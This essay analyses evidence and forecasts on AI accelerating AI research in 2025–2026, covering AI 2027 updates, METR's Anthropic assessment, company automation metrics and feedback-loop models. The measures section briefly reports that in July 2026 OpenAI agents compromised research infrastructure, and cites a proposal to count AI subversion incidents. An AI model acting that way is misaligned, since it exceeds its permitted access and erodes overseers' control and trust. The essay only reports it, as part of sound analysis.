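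Outside checks are valuable because the same people wrote the predictions, judged the outcomes and chose the weights. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that progress was about one month behind the story by the end of September 2025, though it noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. Critics at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure depended mainly on benchmarks and data centres, which show little about AI's effect on the world.

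The authors' estimates rose during 2026. They gave a preliminary figure closer to 75% in July and judged it to be 70% to 90% in August. Revenue was one reason for the rise. AI 2027 had the leading company reaching annualized revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

### The moving date of the automated coder

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the superhuman coder with an easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Each forecast below is a median, the date by which the forecaster gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

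| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to new data. Kokotajlo's median estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5.

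Another part of the change came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what an automated coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the requirement to one-year tasks. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings of task length. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brought his date forward by roughly six months, about a third of the total change.

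In August the group changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and extrapolate the amount by which it exceeds 1. If engineers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, and the excess doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after six months, five times after a year and 17 times after two years.

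This method measures something closer to the milestone, but it relies heavily on engineers' self-reports, which proved unreliable in METR's first trial.

### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI.

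Five days later, the *AI 2027* team brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update used METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of a gain of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. The team calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The figure of 1.7 in November is ahead of a story that reaches 1.9 in December, probably because the 1.9 refers only to software research, while the 1.7 refers to AI progress as a whole. If algorithms still account for half of progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7.

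The result also counted against the group's more recent forecasts. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

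The group used several methods to reach the new date. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating engineers' own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates gives late 2027. The group got the earliest date, February 2027, by running its full model and discarding every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate.

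These results agree less strongly than they appear to, because most depend on the same company and on about a year of data. The February date also relies on the small minority of simulations that matched, possibly for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

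Others were more cautious. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). Naam objects to *AI 2027*, as he does to METR's chart, because AI completes much shorter tasks in real work. Naam and METR could both be right, since his evidence concerns what AI can do alone and METR's concerns how fast a company advances when people and AI work together.

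Within nine months, the prediction about AI's effect on research went from furthest behind schedule to ahead of schedule, partly because of real progress and partly because of better information. The forecast that AI would noticeably speed up AI research by the end of 2026 now looks about right for at least one company. The large research speedups forecast for 2027 remain untested.

### *Situational Awareness*

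Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, had described a similar sequence in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might compress ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

He measured progress in powers of ten. Computing power for the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed roughly another threefold, for a combined factor of about ten. He added gains from giving models tools and more time to think. He reasoned that a few factors of ten had turned GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, into GPT-4, which he compared to a clever schoolchild, and he expected a similar number to produce a model comparable to a researcher.

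Several of his shorter-term predictions have come due:

- He expected AI to outpace many university graduates by 2025 or 2026. On written examinations it clearly does, and in July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he did not specify the tasks, and AI still can't do everything a graduate does in an ordinary job.
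- He expected a training cluster that used about one gigawatt of power, as much as a large power station produces, by about 2026. This was close to right. xAI, for instance, built its Colossus 2 data centre on roughly that scale.
- He expected the largest training runs to keep growing at the old rate. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had yet run one substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released a year before. The companies keep these figures secret, so this is uncertain, but the prediction was probably too fast.
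- He extrapolated that a company such as Google or Microsoft would earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. Large companies rarely report AI revenue separately. Anthropic's $65 billion in July suggests that he was somewhat early but had the right order of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted much of the investment in AI and some of the abilities it would produce. His evidence for an intelligence explosion was an extrapolation from both, and the date he predicted for it has not yet passed.

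### Forecasters who were too slow

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) about future AI results. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

The other three AI benchmarks in the tournament tested mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across all four, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Four results are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the same unexpected improvement in language models raised all of them. But both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite their better general record. The institute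 later set up a standing panel of experts, and in 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from a wider range of people for the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts had also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18, which fits Amodei's forecast about AI-written code. Todd also graded his own March 2025 forecasts as too slow.

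Forecasts made for 2025 alone fit this pattern less closely. In a survey at the start of that year, participants expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by December, but it reached only 81%. However, they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of the overshoot on benchmarks. It also describes a disagreement that benchmark scores cannot settle. Some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they expect scores to rise slowly. Others also expect it to take a long time, but they expect scores to rise fast and think they measure progress towards such AI poorly. A year of unexpectedly high scores should change the first group's forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but the second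 group can accept those scores without changing its own.

### Asking directly about acceleration

Few of these questions concern the speed of AI research itself, but METR asked about it in a small pilot study in 2025. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, by 2029, AI would advance as much in a single year as it recently had in three. The median expert put the chance at about a fifth, and the median superforecaster at under a tenth.

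METR's later estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 times the earlier pace, is below that threshold and applies to one company, so the question remains open. The estimate is still higher than the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted for 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

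The participants' predictions diverged on what would happen once AI could do research by itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased systems earlier, but they may also be swayed by colleagues who expect success and by owning shares whose value depends on it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

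Seventeen participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most useful for research to themselves. If they are right, forecasters will find it harder to check predictions of acceleration just as those checks become most important. METR's report on Anthropic already depended on access to the company's unreleased models.

The sample is not representative, and only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. They found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through recommendations, so people who rarely think about the subject were unlikely to be included. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as *exponential* growth that eventually continues without people. AI abilities may already be growing exponentially with people in charge, so participants could agree that an explosion was coming and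 still expect quite different speeds.

AI Impacts' larger but older survey, from late 2023, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, even though the two conditions sound nearly the same. Because the answers shifted so much with the wording and within a single year, they are poor evidence of when either will happen.

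In the 2023 survey, 299 of the AI researchers also assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. They answered before AI wrote most of the code at any leading laboratory, and many might answer differently now.

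## How OpenAI and Anthropic measure AI's part in their own research

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let outsiders examine data it normally keeps secret. This evidence is more direct than opinion surveys, but the companies chose most of the measures themselves.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced it had met the first deadline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

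The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. To measure both, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting a few days probably need at least as much help.

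The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too and the definition allows for it. But they make the claim hard to interpret, because a small clarification and a complete change of approach each count as one intervention. The analysis also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include a disproportionate share of open-ended research, where success is hardest to define.

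OpenAI therefore met a loosely defined target on time, by its own measurements. Most of the dated forecasts since 1960 did worse, but Altman was forecasting only eleven months ahead, and his own company did the work and evaluated it.

The March 2028 target, a system that can advance deep learning and AI alignment under human supervision, also lacks a numerical test. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. Because the company stated this condition in advance, a pause for safety would be a legitimate excuse for missing the date.

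### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI also reported how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 worth a day.

Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the working time of the research organisation's staff. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Even if an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, total labour would be about four times as large. The growth equation discounts extra labour for duplicated effort, so at λ = 0.6 this would give only about 2.3 times the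 progress.

The kind of research work AI does matters more than the amount. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. AI has reduced the delay in getting technical help, but people still choose what to investigate.

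OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI does not credit this entirely to agents, because its computing power had also grown.

That computing power seems to be scarce. On 7 August OpenAI introduced safety restrictions on where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, so more agents with more ideas would have to compete for them. This makes the fourth enabling condition, the absence of bottlenecks, doubtful at OpenAI even as agents take over more of the labour.

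### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic publishes a single figure for AI's part in its research, the R&D Automation Index. To produce it, the company rates a sample of its AI research work by how autonomously Claude did each piece. At autonomy level 4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of work Claude leads had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

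Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model might overstate another model's part in the work, or mistake a long and confident record of work for leadership. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and a modest bias could hardly turn 1% into 26%. But the ratings would exaggerate the rise if the records of more recent work contained less of the human discussion that shaped it.

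The index measures AI's share of the work, which can rise without research getting faster. If Claude led a hundred small studies that nobody would otherwise have done, its share would rise, although no researcher would have saved any time and the studies might contribute little. Counts of AI-written code have the same problem.

Six months of data are also too few for a reliable extrapolation. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, Claude will lead half of the work in early 2027 and all of it in early 2028. If it instead follows an S-curve through the same two figures, it passed half in October 2026. Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Any of these projections could be wrong if the rest of the work is harder to automate than the first quarter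 of it.

### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

In Anthropic's test on a small training program, Claude reached a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026, up from about threefold eleven months earlier. The test compares only the running time of one program before and after a model has improved it, so the result is not a research multiplier. The same gain almost certainly does not carry over to Anthropic's largest training runs, because companies have already optimised the code they spend the most money on. AlphaEvolve's improvement to a routine in Gemini's training, for example, shortened the training by only 1%. A 52-fold gain in Anthropic's largest runs would equal about three and a half years of better algorithms at the threefold yearly rate that Aschenbrenner used.

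Even a large gain on real code would speed up only part of the research. Human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test is good evidence that AI can do a demanding piece of AI engineering, which bears on the first enabling condition, but it gives little information about the pace of research as a whole.

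Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development. It cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for original research, but a model reproducing a paper doesn't have to choose the question or find a method that works.

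### From "no sustained doubling" to METR's estimate

Anthropic also estimates the overall pace of its progress, and its estimates rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, the company stated in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI, which did not rule out a smaller effect. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

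METR's November estimate was higher again, at 1.9, and prompted the *AI 2027* team to bring its dates forward. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference between the September and November estimates may therefore be due as much to which models the analysts counted as to a change in the laboratory.

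METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Allowing for uncertainty that the statistics do not capture, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

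Working out the cause of the acceleration was harder. METR was confident that training computing power, the most obvious outside input, had not begun to grow faster and so could not be the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, the start of the faster trend is poor evidence for the feedback loop, and the case for the loop depends on AI having become the main cause during 2026.

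Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the gain for the company could be much smaller. If half of the research work became 12 times as fast and the other half did not change, the research as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast.

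METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. The November findings support that second criticism, because the people METR interviewed said that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions fully autonomously.

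METR gives two further reasons the estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. But further automation could make the acceleration larger than the current figures. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the investigation and was not confident in the result.

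Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

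Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic has conflicting incentives, because a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from appearing to advance quickly but may be reluctant to announce that it has crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

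### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

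Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the full report.

METR's figures are inconclusive. The estimate of 1.9 is just under 2, its range includes values on both sides of 2, and counting only AI's share of the increase would give about 1.7. The baseline is also debatable, since the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR suspects that its comparison period was slow. The word "expects" lends some support to Cotra's reading, because a company whose progress is still speeding up could meet the threshold before it has measured a full doubling.

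METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier set of models, those of mid-July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, they crossed it before Anthropic's own measurements showed it.

### An outside test with two unpublished papers

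None of these figures measures whether AI can take a research question and answer it well without guidance. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The papers' authors could judge the results.

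The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to Claude.

Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail. An agent that satisfied the authors half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such tests. The judges may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and a capable person given the same brief might not have satisfied them either. Reviewers in METR's study of AI-written code rejected some human work too.

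One reply to the study is Clark's argument that AI advances mostly through routine engineering. If he is right, agents that do all of the engineering can speed up research a great deal while people supply the judgement, and METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by noahpinion in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, gives a more ambitious reply to general doubts about AI's research ability. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI improved suddenly, where persistence uncovers many results that people had missed. If so, AI could become good at research just as abruptly.

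The comparison with mathematics is weaker where results are hard to check. A program can verify a formal proof in minutes, and a failed attempt wastes little. An idea for training a better model may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, which takes months and a great deal of computing power. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test quickly and with little computing power.

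### Naam's critique

The most extensive criticism of the laboratories' evidence, Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), came before METR's report. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with other technologies, but he doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway acceleration.

He starts from the gap between tests and daily work, which is also the basis of his objection to METR's chart. He thinks the more impressive numbers have sharply diminishing returns, so a large increase in AI activity produces a much smaller increase in progress. OpenAI partly agrees. It warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

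Naam argues that AI companies have kept up their pace only by using exponentially more money and computing power. As ideas get harder to find, better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Chip design followed this pattern for decades, with better software and far more researchers together producing steady growth. If AI research works the same way, AI could do a large and rising share of it while progress continues at the old rate.

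He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If AI improved by 10%, a loop just strong enough to keep going would speed up research enough to produce another 10%, then another. At a fifth of that strength, the first 10% would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total would never exceed 12.5%. At a tenth, the total would be about 11%. AI would still make a useful contribution, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last unless people and money supplied new improvements from outside the loop.

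In an October follow-up on whether a million AI agents working in parallel could create superintelligence, Naam argued that large groups of agents also have diminishing returns. Others reached similar conclusions. According to noahpinion, Theo Jaffee noted that AI has not fully automated even OpenAI's smaller research tasks, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

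Part of Naam's critique is now outdated. He wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration, and METR reported one five weeks later. He had only public evidence. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

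METR's result is weaker evidence against the estimate of the loop's strength. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could double the pace of research once and then add little more, because the remaining work depends on human judgement or computing power. To refute Naam, the laboratories would have to show that each improvement in AI brings a further gain in speed at least as large as the last, and one year of data from one company is not enough to show that. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

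### The measures still missing

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, March 2026) argues that benchmarks, the main evidence so far, may not reflect how much AI research is automated or the effects of that automation. It recommends that companies and independent organisations track a wider set of measures.

One useful measure would be how researchers spend their time. OpenAI's September report shows which kinds of work its agents do, but has no matching breakdown for people. If researchers spend most of the day checking results and waiting for experiments, faster coding will do little to speed up research. If they now spend it choosing between many finished experiments, their judgement has become the constraint. A breakdown repeated every few months would show which bottleneck is growing and be harder to misread than a count of agent-workdays.

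Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to AI instead of people. If AI gets cheaper and can readily replace human labour, a company should spend a growing share of its budget on it. If that share falls as AI gets cheaper, this suggests that AI is a poor substitute for people and that scarce human work limits research overall. OpenAI's figure for daily AI spending per researcher is partial evidence, but the company states it at customer prices and does not compare it with salaries or the cost of experiments.

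*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also asks whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. It proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Such incidents affect research speed as well as safety, because a laboratory that cannot trust its agents has to slow them down or check more of their work by hand.

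OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until governments do, outsiders depend on figures that each company defines for itself. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure an input, Anthropic's 26% measures a share of the work, and METR's doubling measures a rate of progress. Nobody can convert one into another to find out whether AI is speeding up one laboratory more than the other.

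## Whether AI's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration

AI can double the pace of research at a laboratory without making progress self-accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They worked out how strong the feedback loop would have to be, and in September 2026 they roughly estimated that it was not yet strong enough.

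### Three links in the loop

More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

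The return to research is the gain in algorithmic efficiency from extra research effort, which is r in the growth equation. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half the computing power to train an equally capable system. The response of research effort is how much more research a laboratory effectively does when its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about this term. The response of capability is how much better AI becomes when algorithms improve and computing power stays the same.

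If the product were 0.5, the loop would double the effect of outside inputs, but progress would still depend on them. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with a loop of about that strength. If the product were 1.1, each gain would be larger than the last.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. In Epoch's data, models trained with three times as much computing power score about seven points higher. If better algorithms help as much as extra computing power does, gaining one point takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms.

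On their figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. This means 15% more research effort produces 15% better algorithms, which produce the next point. The loop can sustain itself only if each new point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

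The 9% could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. Finally, research effort includes experiments as well as engineers' work.

But 9% is an average, and the condition depends on how much the next point adds. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. Anthropic's staff polls are weak evidence, but taken at face value, the doubling they showed from Claude Mythos 5 to the newest internal model would exceed the threshold of 15% per point if the newer model scored less than five points higher.

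The threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the same calculation to each growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues list. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining of small models | 42% |
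| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | all stages of training | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 9% per point is already enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

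The calibration therefore can't show whether the laboratories have passed the threshold. But it suggests that the loop is closer to self-sustaining than Naam thought when he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger.

### Progress after full automation

Chan and colleagues emphasise that once AI could do all AI research, the number of automated researchers would grow in step with software efficiency. The second and third terms would then multiply to 1, so only r would matter.

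They rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up:

1. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^0.39, where A is the quality of the software.
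2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, provided that r stayed at this level and no bottleneck intervened.

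A λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard equation assumes that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is at most 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years if λ is 1 and about three if λ is 0.6. These are still dramatic accelerations, but their speed depends on λ as well as r.

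The calculation may also underestimate the acceleration, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden growth of the research workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that equals the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

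Estimates of r are uncertain. In the years Ho and Whitfill studied, computing power grew along with research effort, so some gains credited to software may have come from larger computers. Some software improvements also work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with plenty of computing power and fairly small ones without it. Both problems make r look too high. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have favoured large-scale methods because companies kept buying chips, and that they might find methods suited to smaller runs if the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which makes r look too low.

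The two papers are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. Suppose r is 1.4 and the other two terms now multiply to 0.4. The product is 0.56, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If AI later takes over all the research, the other two terms multiply to 1, the product rises to 1.4 and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Cunningham paper when they write that current gains have not reached the threshold but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. A self-sustaining acceleration can still be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

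### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires implausible assumptions about growth. Rapid improvement would have to continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but good ideas usually get harder to find. His evidence includes Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep improving chips at the same pace.

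The usual reply is that r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Progress can still speed up if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Chip makers had to hire the extra researchers, whereas a laboratory with fully automated research would get them from its own software improvements. Falling output per researcher therefore shows that progress slows when the workforce is fixed, which both sides accept.

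The reply works only while r stays above 1, and nobody knows whether it would through nine doublings, which would make software about 500 times better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, and that economists have mostly checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against forecasts of growth that continues for many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against forecasts of a tenfold acceleration that lasts a year or two.

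### Computing power for experiments

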